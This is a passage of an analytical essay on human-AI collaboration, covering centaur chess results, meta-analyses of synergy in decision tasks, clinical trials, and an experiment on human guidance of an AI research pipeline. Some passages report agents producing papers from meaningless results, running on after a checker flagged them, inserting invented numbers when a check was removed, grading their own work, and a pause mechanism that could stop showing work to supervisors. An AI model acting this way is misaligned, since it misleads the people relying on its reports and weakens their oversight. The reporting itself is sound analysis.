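Centaurs had lost their lead over engines by the Ultimate Challenge of 2017. An engine called Zor won, and the best centaur came third. A participant who posts as Ozymandias compiled the results after 20 rounds in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* and corrected several entries that had the wrong playing mode. Zor scored 11.5 points from 20 games, and several centaurs scored 11. Together the centaurs scored 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49%. This figure is rough because it includes games between two centaurs, and because some of the weakest entrants played mostly as centaurs. About 89% of the games were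 draws.

The players disagreed about what a person could still contribute. In a later thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias wrote that a centaur was still better than an engine, but by so little that choosing between them had become a matter of style. Another participant said he played better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and pick an aggressive move when engines differed. A third, Thomas Zipproth, said that most wins came from errors in prepared openings or from games against a few weak entrants. The same thread includes a statement under the name of Patrik Schoupal, a leading centaur, that engines could now draw without help and that no human could suggest anything the engines had not already found.

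People continued to claim that centaurs still beat engines after the evidence no longer supported it. In 2017 Kasparov said he was confident that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best computers. In 2018 the writer James Bridle claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. This idea may come from the amateurs' win in 2005, but they were playing against the engines of that year. The centaurs who led in 2014 were invited specialists with only a small lead, and in 2017 centaurs had no lead.

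### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and the international federation allows them to use engines, so if people can still add something given enough time, it ought to show here. In the 1960s, well before engines were any help, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship, which finished in October 2022. Only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. The poster ran some of that player's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so the player probably lost them for reasons unrelated to the moves.

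Draws become more common as players get stronger, even without computers. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match were decisive, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. When both sides use engines, they make even fewer mistakes serious enough to lose a game.

Draws also make it hard to measure what a person adds. Two players who each improve slightly on their engines may draw, and so may two who copy them. Every entrant in the championship is a person who may use an engine, so there is no engine-only score for comparison. These players rarely beat one another, which is consistent with Schoupal's view but does not prove it.

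### Choosing between two partners

Much of the person's work in freestyle chess was choosing between engines that disagreed, and software can do that too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten chess programs with different strategies and switches to another when one gets stuck. Its developers based it on AlphaZero, and it played better than AlphaZero alone. Different players could still make up for each other's weaknesses without a person choosing between them.

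Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how hard that choice is with a team of two chess programs. Maia had learned from human games to play as people do, at the level of a strong amateur, while Leela had learned only by playing against itself. Neither searched through possible continuations. When the programs agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of the two moves. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened version of Stockfish, starting from 500 opening positions with each colour.

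| Who chose the move | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Expert manager, shallow search | 47.8% |
| Expert manager, best result | 50.1% |
| Trained network | 54.4% |
| Oracle | 79.9% |

The expert manager was a stronger version of Stockfish that scored both proposed moves. The trained network was not given the rules of chess. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where the partners disagreed, had the team play on from each of the two moves, and recorded which move did better. In the test games, the network received the position but not the proposed moves, and selected which partner to follow. The oracle simulated both moves with full knowledge of how the opponent would reply, and chose the one that turned out better.

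Both realistic managers produced synergy. Measured from Maia's score, the expert achieved about a quarter of the oracle's gain, and the network just over a third. Making the expert a stronger player hardly improved the team. At its deepest search, the expert would have scored 94% playing alone, but as a manager it never got the team much above 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the expert judging each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It might choose a move that wins only with precise follow-up, which Maia and Leela would fail to find. The network had learned how the game tends to go when these two partners continue it.

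The gain shrank when the partners were unequal. With a somewhat stronger Leela, both managers still improved on Leela's score, the expert by more than the network. With much stronger versions of Leela, neither manager produced any synergy. The oracle still found considerable gains, though it rarely chose the weaker partner, Maia, so Maia was useful in a few important positions that the managers could not identify.

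The oracle exaggerates how much a real team could gain, because no player knows all of an opponent's replies in advance. The experiment also involved no people. The manager could only choose between two moves, while a person on a centaur team could also ask an engine to look further into a line, as Günes might have done.

### What carries over to other work

Chess shows that a person can sometimes improve on an AI that is much better than she is. Centaurs were still slightly ahead of engines in 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Such an advantage can also disappear, as the accuracy ceiling would suggest. Once engines rarely made losing mistakes, a person had little left to correct, and her own mistakes could do more harm than her corrections did good.

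*ai chess* claims that every field of knowledge is now going through the same phases. One game is not enough evidence for that, and chess differs from most work in ways that affect what a person can add. A chess player and an engine see the same board. In other work the person may know things the AI does not, as the manager did about the German approval rules, and can then contribute even if the AI reasons better. But a chess player gets a reliable result after every game and can try the same opening again. Shoresh and Loewenstein could train their network because they could play out both moves thousands of times. The launch of the bicycle lights in Germany can't be repeated like that to learn when to trust the manager over the agent.

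The rules of chess also fix the objective, which is to win, so a centaur cannot choose the wrong one. Tournament results therefore don't show how a team performs when a person such as the manager chooses a bad objective.

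## Experiments on single judgements

Many experiments on human-AI teams test one judgement at a time. A participant reads a hotel review or looks at an X-ray, sees what an AI suggests, and gives a final answer. The researchers know the right answer, so they can score the person, the AI and the team on the same kind of case. They also fix the objective, as the rules do in chess. These experiments can therefore test for synergy directly, and they cover a much wider range of tasks than chess experiments do. However, the person usually decides only once, at the end.

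### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They converted every result to Hedges' *g* because the experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error or quality. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one group's average score was half a standard deviation higher than the other's.

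On average, teams did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). So there was augmentation but no synergy. Results differed widely between kinds of experiment.

| Team compared with its better member | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
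| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI when alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document or making an image combines insight, which people may be better at, with routine filling-in, which the AI may be better at. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice.

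The last two rows of the table show the largest difference. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was stronger, but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, which used different tasks but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. The AI was right in 73% of cases in both experiments below.

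| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. Some arithmetic makes this plausible, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are independent and that the team always chooses one of their two answers. On the hotel reviews, the team's score of 69% then means that it sided with the right partner in about 60% of the cases where only one was right. Always following the AI would have been correct in 69% of those cases. On the birds, the team sided with the right partner in about 86% of such cases, while always following the person would have been correct in 61%.

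The AI in these experiments is out of date, because most of the systems were classifiers that predate current language models. The overall figure of −0.23 also depends on how often researchers paired people with an AI that was better than they were. As AI improves, more work falls under the last row of the first table, where the losses were largest.

### Experiments with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, is an analysis that updates itself. It uses AI agents to search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than their better member alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

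The second figure is based on much less evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so the rest can be used only to estimate augmentation. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outliers from the 54 experiments behind the synergy estimate, the estimate shrank to −0.20 but remained clearly negative.

The automated method has its own risks. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different model family, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. These results are reassuring, but both models might misread an experimental design in the same way, and the confidence intervals don't account for that possibility. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so most of the AI systems in it are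 probably older than those now in use.

Both analyses also hold the team to a slightly unfair standard, because researchers identify the better partner from the measured scores, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly luck. If the person, the AI and the team were all equally good, the team would still score slightly below the apparent better partner on average. This could account for part of a small loss where the person and the AI perform about equally well, but it is a poor explanation for a loss of half a standard deviation where the AI is much better.

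### Whether people had a chance to learn

A participant who never finds out whether her answers were right has little chance of learning when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included a condition with feedback on the correct answer. The typical experiment had a single session, no practice and about 30 cases. Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for results with and without feedback, and with and without the AI explaining how it reached its answer. The last row of the table comes from the supplement to their preprint, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*.

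| Results | *g* without feedback | *g* with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answer | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI gave no explanation | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

The brackets hold 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Only one of the six estimates is clearly different from zero, and it shows that teams did worse than their better member when the AI explained itself and nobody told the participants whether they were right. Among results with explanations, *g* was 0.60 higher (0 to 0.94) when participants got feedback. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against what happened. Otherwise, a fluent explanation may only make advice more convincing,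 whether the advice is right or wrong.

The comparison doesn't show that feedback caused the difference, because no experiment varied it. The experiments with feedback also differed from the others in their tasks, AIs and participants. Their tasks included screening baggage X-rays, sorting recyclables and classifying leaves. If researchers tend to give feedback on tasks that people are good at, the results with feedback would show more synergy even if no participant had learned anything, because teams do better when the person is the stronger partner. Berger and colleagues re-ran the analysis with each of the characteristics that the 2024 analysis had recorded, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 models. This makes it less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the difference, but it doesn't rule out a combination of them or something nobody recorded.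 The estimate for feedback with explanations also comes from only 24 results. Berger and colleagues call the findings correlational, and the description of human learning in their paper's title changed from "crucial" in the preprint to "promising" in the published version.

Learning to trust a better AI is also not enough for synergy. In three studies with records of each trial, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This raises the team's score towards the AI's but doesn't by itself raise it above the AI's.

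Even if feedback works, it is easiest to give in a laboratory. All 370 results came from artificial settings, and participants who got feedback nearly always got it after every case. The bicycle-light manager would have to wait a year or two after accepting the forecast for Germany to learn whether it was right, and by then she could blame a poor result on the weather, the price or a competitor.

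### How much of the possible gain teams capture

The ceiling derived earlier, the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases where only the person is right, can be used to calculate how much of the possible gain a team has achieved. The experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* provides the data for this calculation. Xu, Dahmani, Jain and their colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources to test knowledge, factual accuracy, the reading of long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The researchers dropped one source on which the AI was almost perfect and used part of the rest to tune their rule for combining answers, which left 952 questions for the test.

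A majority vote of the participants was right on 49.9% of those questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI. The best combination scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four more right answers in 952. Picking the right answer whenever either the majority or the AI had it would have added 8.9 points, for a score of about 77.8%, so the combination captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The researchers estimated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.4 points, so the true gain may be zero.

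The trained network in the chess experiment could learn from thousands of played-out disagreements, and it captured over a third of the possible gain. The rule here could use only the AI's confidence and, in some versions, the people's confidence. It left 93% to 99% of the questions to the AI.

The AI's confidence was least useful on the deception questions, where people had the most to offer. It predicted whether the AI's answers were right no better than chance. On one set of these questions, Hidden Agenda, people scored 83.3% and the AI scored 81.7%, and they made different mistakes. People noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI noticed technical threats. Neither GPT-5-mini nor the untrained participants were the best available, and experts might have added more on the scientific questions.

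### Forecasting which ventures will succeed

Judgements about the future are a harder test, because nobody can have seen the answers. In the working paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict how much money 30 American technology ventures would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Each forecaster saw the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of ventures in both orders, and the researchers turned these into a ranking. A group of 346 managers shared the same comparisons, making three each, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 ventures on camera without any technology.

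The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the managers' combined ranking 0.19 and the weakest investor 0.04. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the combined ranking scored 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

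A standard formula shows why. If two rankings correlate with the outcome at *r*₁ and *r*₂, and with each other at *r*₁₂, then their average correlates with the outcome at roughly

(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2(1 + *r*₁₂)).

With correlations of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.45 for the investor, the average of their rankings beats Gemini's alone only if the two rankings correlate with each other at less than about 0.29. The reported result of 0.67 implies that they correlated at about 0.58, the top of the range the paper gives for agreement between the investors and the leading models. At that level, most of what the investor got right was already in Gemini's ranking, while his errors pulled the average away from it. Giving him less weight would have reduced the damage, but even the ideal weights, calculated with hindsight, would have left the correlation at 0.74 to two decimal places.

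The experiment combined finished rankings. The investor and the model never discussed a venture, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they had, as Csaszar and colleagues point out. Nobody knew anything that wasn't in the summary, which also removed a person's best chance of contributing. An investor who had met the founders or used the product might have made errors that overlapped less with the model's.

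The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers picked Gemini as the best model after seeing the results, whereas a firm would have had to pick one beforehand. The models' ranking in a second sample of 26 projects correlated with their ranking in the first at only about 0.54. The difference between Gemini and the best investor was also just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.063).

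The results also depend on the choice of measure. An investor mostly cares about finding the few big successes. The five ventures that the managers ranked highest had raised 85% as much as the true top five, about as good a result as several leading models achieved, while the best investor's five had raised 50%. But a single venture raised more than a third of all the money, so this measure depends heavily on a few picks. Neither measure gives a reason to add the best investor to Gemini, though the managers' result shows that people with a low overall correlation can still recognise the big successes.

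### Trials in medicine

Some randomised trials in medicine also tested the AI alone on the same cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the improvement it could have brought.

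*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a later trial, organised the collaboration more carefully. In it, 70 clinicians worked with a custom version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%. The average with conventional resources was 75%, so both arrangements helped. The AI alone scored 90%. The teams' scores were not significantly different from that, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI.

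These clinicians closed between half and two thirds of the gap between conventional work and the AI, while the physicians in the 2024 trial closed about an eighth. The structured discussion may explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish that because the trials used different models, cases and scoring.

"AI alone" also has a narrow meaning when the case is already written up, because someone has questioned and examined the patient, decided which details matter and put them in order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested AI assistance in a setting closer to practice, with physicians conducting simulated consultations. The augmentation was substantial: after statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI assistance and 62.3% without it.

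Better diagnoses don't necessarily make patients better off. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, some of whom had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even a useful system could have prevented only a few. The trial compared officers with and without the AI, so it provides evidence about augmentation and safety but not about synergy.

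### Why the person's final decision falls short

A team's losses can come from good advice that the person rejects or from bad advice that she accepts. The shares used for the ceiling separate the two: *B* (both right), *M* (only the machine) and *P* (only the person). Suppose she accepts a share *s* of the good advice in *M* and holds on to a share *k* of her own right answers in *P*. If the team can only choose between the two answers, its accuracy is

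*T* = *B* + *sM* + *kP*.

The AI alone would score *B* + *M*, so the team beats it only if *kP* > (1 − *s*)*M*, meaning that she must correct more errors than she introduces.

Suppose the AI is the only one right on 25% of cases and the person is the only one right on 5%. Even if she never gives up a right answer, the team does worse than the AI alone once she rejects more than one in five of the correct suggestions that differ from her own answer. Staying under that limit is hard because she has to accept advice she disagrees with. This helps to explain why teams in the 2024 analysis fell so far behind a stronger AI. When she is the stronger partner, the shares are reversed, and her habit of preferring her own answer does much less harm.

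In the 2024 medical trial, the model by itself scored 16 points above the control group, but using it raised physicians' scores by only two points. The physicians may have seen correct suggestions and rejected them. Some may also never have received those suggestions, because a physician who asks a vague question can get a worse answer than the researchers got by giving the model the full case. These two problems need different remedies, and the scores alone don't show which one occurred.

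In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians with AI advice did better overall than those without, but the gain depended on how the advice was presented. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher than in the control group with the model's standard output (−1.8 to 11.8) and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses (−4.0 to 9.0), so neither format was a clear improvement.

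*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* has more direct evidence on bad advice. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, the researchers showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But they improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had got right and by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. About two thirds of the total improvement came from questions the AI had got right.

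The researchers call this over-reliance. That term is harsher than the figures justify, because participants did no worse on average when the AI was wrong. They were unable to use its suggestions to find its mistakes. However, the researchers' reading of individual answers partly supports their diagnosis. On tedious questions, some participants used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

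Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can produce both kinds of error. Suppose the person forms an opinion first and then accepts advice only when it agrees with hers. In the formula *s* is 0 and *k* is 1, so the team's accuracy is *B* + *P*, which is what she would have scored alone, though the AI may change how sure she is. If she reads the advice first, the bias may instead lead her to look for reasons why the AI is right and overlook signs that it isn't.

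Agreement between the person and the agent is some evidence that an answer is right. With the accuracies from the hotel reviews and independent errors, an answer they both gave would be right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the person's answers in general. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, agreement is much weaker evidence, and the person can't tell this from a single case. For example, a manager who already favours Germany will easily agree with an agent that has read the same optimistic trade press.

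A designer can choose whether the person gives an opinion before or after seeing the AI's. If people cling to their first opinion, clinicians who give one before seeing the AI's should benefit less from it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their opinion first did score slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first, 82% against 85%, but the difference was not significant. Asking the person first is also useful because it records what she thought before the AI could influence her, which is the data that learned deferral needs.

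### Training the AI for the team's accuracy

Developers normally train an AI to be right as often as possible by itself. If a person will make the final decision, another approach is to train it for the accuracy of the decisions she makes with it. On each case, let *q* be the chance that she follows the AI. The quantity to minimise is then

*q* × (the AI's expected loss) + (1 − *q*) × (the person's expected loss).

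This resembles the learned deferral of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, but their system decides who answers, while *q* here describes the person's behaviour, which the developer can only predict.

An example shows what such training can gain and how it can fail. Half of a firm's cases are familiar to an employee, and she gets 90% of them right. The other half are unfamiliar, and she gets 50% of them right. One AI is right on 85% of both kinds. Another is right on 70% of the familiar cases and 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so its overall accuracy is lower, at 82.5%. If she decides the familiar cases herself and follows the AI on the others, the team is right on 87.5% of cases with the first AI and 92.5% with the second. The team does better with the specialised AI because most of that AI's mistakes are on familiar cases, which she decides herself.

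The specialised AI loses its advantage if she also follows it on more than two thirds of the familiar cases, and if she follows it on every case, she ends up with its 82.5%. She might instead stop following the AI where it could help, as in the model by Amin, Yin and Khanna. A system trained for one pattern of reliance can therefore be worse than an ordinary one when the pattern changes, for instance because a new employee takes over or the old one gets busy.

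There is little evidence that this works with current systems and real users. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, some earlier work directly optimises the joint performance of person and machine, but most methods for combining them have been shown to work only on narrow prediction tasks with fairly weak AI. Berger and colleagues classed just four of the 370 results in the 2024 analysis as coming from a system that had learned when to offer advice. In nearly all the others, every participant got the same kind of help at the same point in every case.

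### Dividing a judgement into parts

Teams can also use their members' different strengths by giving the person and the AI different parts of the question, so that the person does not have to choose between two complete answers. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Their pooled *g* for synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a considerable loss to a large gain. In *AutoAnalysis*, some division of labour was associated with higher augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, so they treat this association as a hypothesis for new experiments.

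Xu, Dahmani and their colleagues had the AI break each of the same low-confidence questions into about nine parts. It gave people the parts on which it had low confidence, roughly a fifth of them, and combined their answers with its own into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The 122 questions came from eight sources, so each of these figures is based on a small number of questions.

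The method failed on all three sets of deception questions because the system divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. Sample size had little to do with the failure. In one conversation, an AI gave gardening advice, and the question was whether that AI was behaving suspiciously. The system divided the gardening into parts, none of which covered the AI's behaviour, so no participant had the chance to answer the question.

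## Experiments on multi-step work with different decision points

A person who sees only a finished answer can accept or reject it. In a longer project she can also change the plan before the work starts, or send back an analysis while there is still time to redo it. Experiments on such projects can compare intervention regimes, which are fixed rules for how often and at which stages a person steps into an AI's work. The theory suggests giving guidance on the goal early and checking the work late, but before it becomes too hard to fix. Each result takes hours of work and someone then has to grade it, so the experiments tend to be small. They also go out of date as AI improves, so it matters which model each one used and when.

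### A research pipeline under seven regimes

AutoResearchClaw (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of AI agents that takes a research idea, mostly in machine learning, and tries to turn it into a finished paper in 23 stages. The agents search the literature, form hypotheses and design an experiment. They then write and run the code, repair it if it fails, and analyse the results. Finally, they draft, review and revise the paper and check its citations. At two stages, three agents with assigned roles debate the work. When they form hypotheses, for example, one proposes bold ideas, one checks whether the hardware and time allow them, and one looks for weaknesses.

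The experiment, published in May 2026, used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex throughout and ran seven regimes on the same ten topics. The CoPilot regime gave guidance at the six stages the researchers considered most important. Another regime kept only the first three of these stages, and a third kept only the last three. Some runs ended without a valid paper. Each valid paper got a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance. The last column of the table multiplies the acceptance rate by the number of valid papers.

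| Regime | Stages with guidance | Valid papers | Mean score | Acceptance rate | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality review | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
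| CoPilot | All six of the stages in the two rows above | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight, at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

CoPilot scored much higher than both full automation and approval at every stage (Step-by-Step). The acceptance rates and mean scores count only valid papers, which inflates the results of regimes in which some runs failed. Over all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven acceptable papers, Step-by-Step five and full automation two. If an invalid run counts as zero, CoPilot averages 5.8, Step-by-Step 5.2 and full automation 3.2, which reduces CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step from 2.1 points to 0.6.

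### What early and late guidance repaired

Early guidance mainly made experiments feasible. On topic T02, a comparison of methods for combining several models, the agents planned to test 240 combinations of settings. The guidance cut this to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. Early guidance alone raised the average score only from 4.03 to 4.28, because an experiment that runs properly can still lead to a paper that claims too much.

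Late guidance dealt with those claims by making the conclusions match the measurements and adding the study's limits to the paper. This produced some of the strongest individual papers, but only six of the ten runs were valid. Comments on a draft can't supply measurements that the experiment never produced. This is the case from the theory in which a final check finds a fault too late to repair it.

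The fully automated run failed more subtly on topic T10, which compared versions of cross-validation to find which works best with small samples. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing. All eight versions showed exactly zero bias and zero variance, so there was nothing to compare. The agents still wrote a complete paper, which scored 4.0. It passed the system's check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements.

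In the CoPilot run, the guidance was to check that the versions gave different results, make sure a slow version fitted the time budget, and claim only what the logs supported. The resulting paper compared nine procedures that did differ, stated its limitations and scored 8.0.

Guidance on the draft could not have fixed the automated T10 paper without a new experiment, but fixing it may not have required a person. An automatic checker had already flagged the identical results, and the run continued anyway. A rule that stops the run when every condition gives the same result might have been enough.

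### How well the result holds up

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted guidance consistently beats both full automation and approval at every stage (Step-by-Step), but they ran each regime only once per topic. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, equally good regimes would show a gap at least as large as the one over full automation (seven papers to two) about 7% of the time. They would show a gap at least as large as the one over Step-by-Step (seven to five) about 65% of the time. The advantage over full automation is therefore suggestive, and the advantage over Step-by-Step could easily be chance.

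Luck also seems to have had a large effect on the number of valid papers. Full automation and Post-Experiment are identical until stage 14, when the agents analyse the results. Of the 13 invalid runs across all regimes, 11 failed at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper if the experiment produced no usable results. Yet full automation had eight valid papers and Post-Experiment had six. The simplest explanation is that some runs go better than others by chance, though late guidance may have made the system stricter about weak results.

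The low score for Step-by-Step is puzzling. It covered all six CoPilot stages, and each regime is supposed to have received the same guidance at the stages it covered. Most of its other 17 stages received only an approval. Liu and colleagues say these approvals add noise without information, but they don't show how an approval could lower a paper's score by two points. Chance or the extra pauses that CoPilot allowed might explain some of the gap.

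No live person took part in any regime. The interventions were scripts described as expert, and the experiment's appendix doesn't identify who wrote them. The Step-by-Step result is therefore little evidence of what would happen with a real supervisor, whether one who reads every stage or one who gets tired and stops reading. In an audit of 20 outputs from full automation and Step-by-Step, the abstract came before the title in all 20, and the same figure was inserted twice in 16. A person reading the drafts would probably have noticed these errors.

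The scripts may also have been written with hindsight. On T10, the guidance called for exactly the check that the automated run had failed. If the writer had already seen that failure, the experiment shows how much it helps to know in advance what will go wrong, and supervisors of new research seldom know that.

The appendix doesn't list a judge for the papers either. The two T10 scores come from the pipeline's own quality review at stage 20. If the other scores do too, the system was grading its own work. Another test in the same paper shows how such scores can mislead. When the researchers removed the check against invented numbers, acceptable papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained numbers that weren't in any record of the experiments.

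A second comparison, on 25 topics, described its grading method more clearly and found a smaller benefit. Two AI reviewers scored the code, its execution and the analysis of the results from 0 to 1, and human experts checked a subset. CoPilot scored 0.648 and full automation 0.596, with nearly four fifths of CoPilot's gain coming from better analysis. Two rival systems, also fully automated and using the same model, scored 0.511 and 0.419. The design of the automated system made more difference than the guidance, although this test did not grade finished papers.

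The amount of human attention involved is also uncertain. The paper's summary table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot needs about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step by the table's figures, and about two thirds as many by the text's. The text's figure for CoPilot may include extra pauses, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

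The money spent on human guidance could instead pay for more automated runs. In a separate test on the same ten topics, the researchers ran full automation three times per topic and kept the best-scoring paper. These papers averaged 5.62, higher than Step-by-Step's average. A run costs about $3 to $15 in model use, so two more runs may cost less than an hour of an expert's time. But only three of the ten papers reached the acceptance score, compared with seven for CoPilot. Keeping the best of three scores also selects partly for lucky grading. A fair test would give guided and automated runs the same total budget and have independent people grade the results.

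### SmartPause and the timing of questions

CoPilot also included SmartPause, which pauses the work at points not fixed in advance. At each stage the system estimates its uncertainty, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, it asks the researcher to decide. The threshold depends on her past answers, so the system pauses more often at stages where she often overrides it and carries on without her at stages where she nearly always approves.

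This trigger for a question combines low confidence with a simple form of learned deferral. Its weakness is that it learns how often the person disagrees, regardless of whether she is right. A manager who keeps replacing the agent's sources with worse ones would get more chances to do so. If she approves drafts without reading them, the system will learn to stop showing them to her. It will then collect no more answers at that stage, so a decline in its work could go unnoticed unless the designers add occasional checks. The approval record also doesn't reflect how serious an error would be.

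Liu and colleagues didn't test SmartPause separately. Only the CoPilot regime used it, always along with the six fixed stages, so the experiment can't show whether SmartPause chose good moments to ask.

### Guided and unguided papers from other systems

PaperClaw, a similar system from June 2026, sets the criteria for each hypothesis test beforehand, adds follow-up hypotheses only after a positive result, and starts writing once it judges the evidence sufficient. The user can redirect the next hypothesis or ask for a redraft at any time, and the system repeats only the affected stages. In *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared one guided paper with one that the system had completed alone. Anthropic's Claude graded both without being told which system had produced them. Ye, Liu and colleagues don't name the model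 that did the research when they describe the comparison.

Both papers scored 7.0 overall according to the text, but the unguided paper's score is 6.5 in the table. Either way, the difference is much smaller than the one between CoPilot and full automation. The papers scored the same for soundness and experimental rigour, and the guided one scored higher for clarity (8.0 against 7.1). They were on different topics, so even a real difference might not be due to the guidance.

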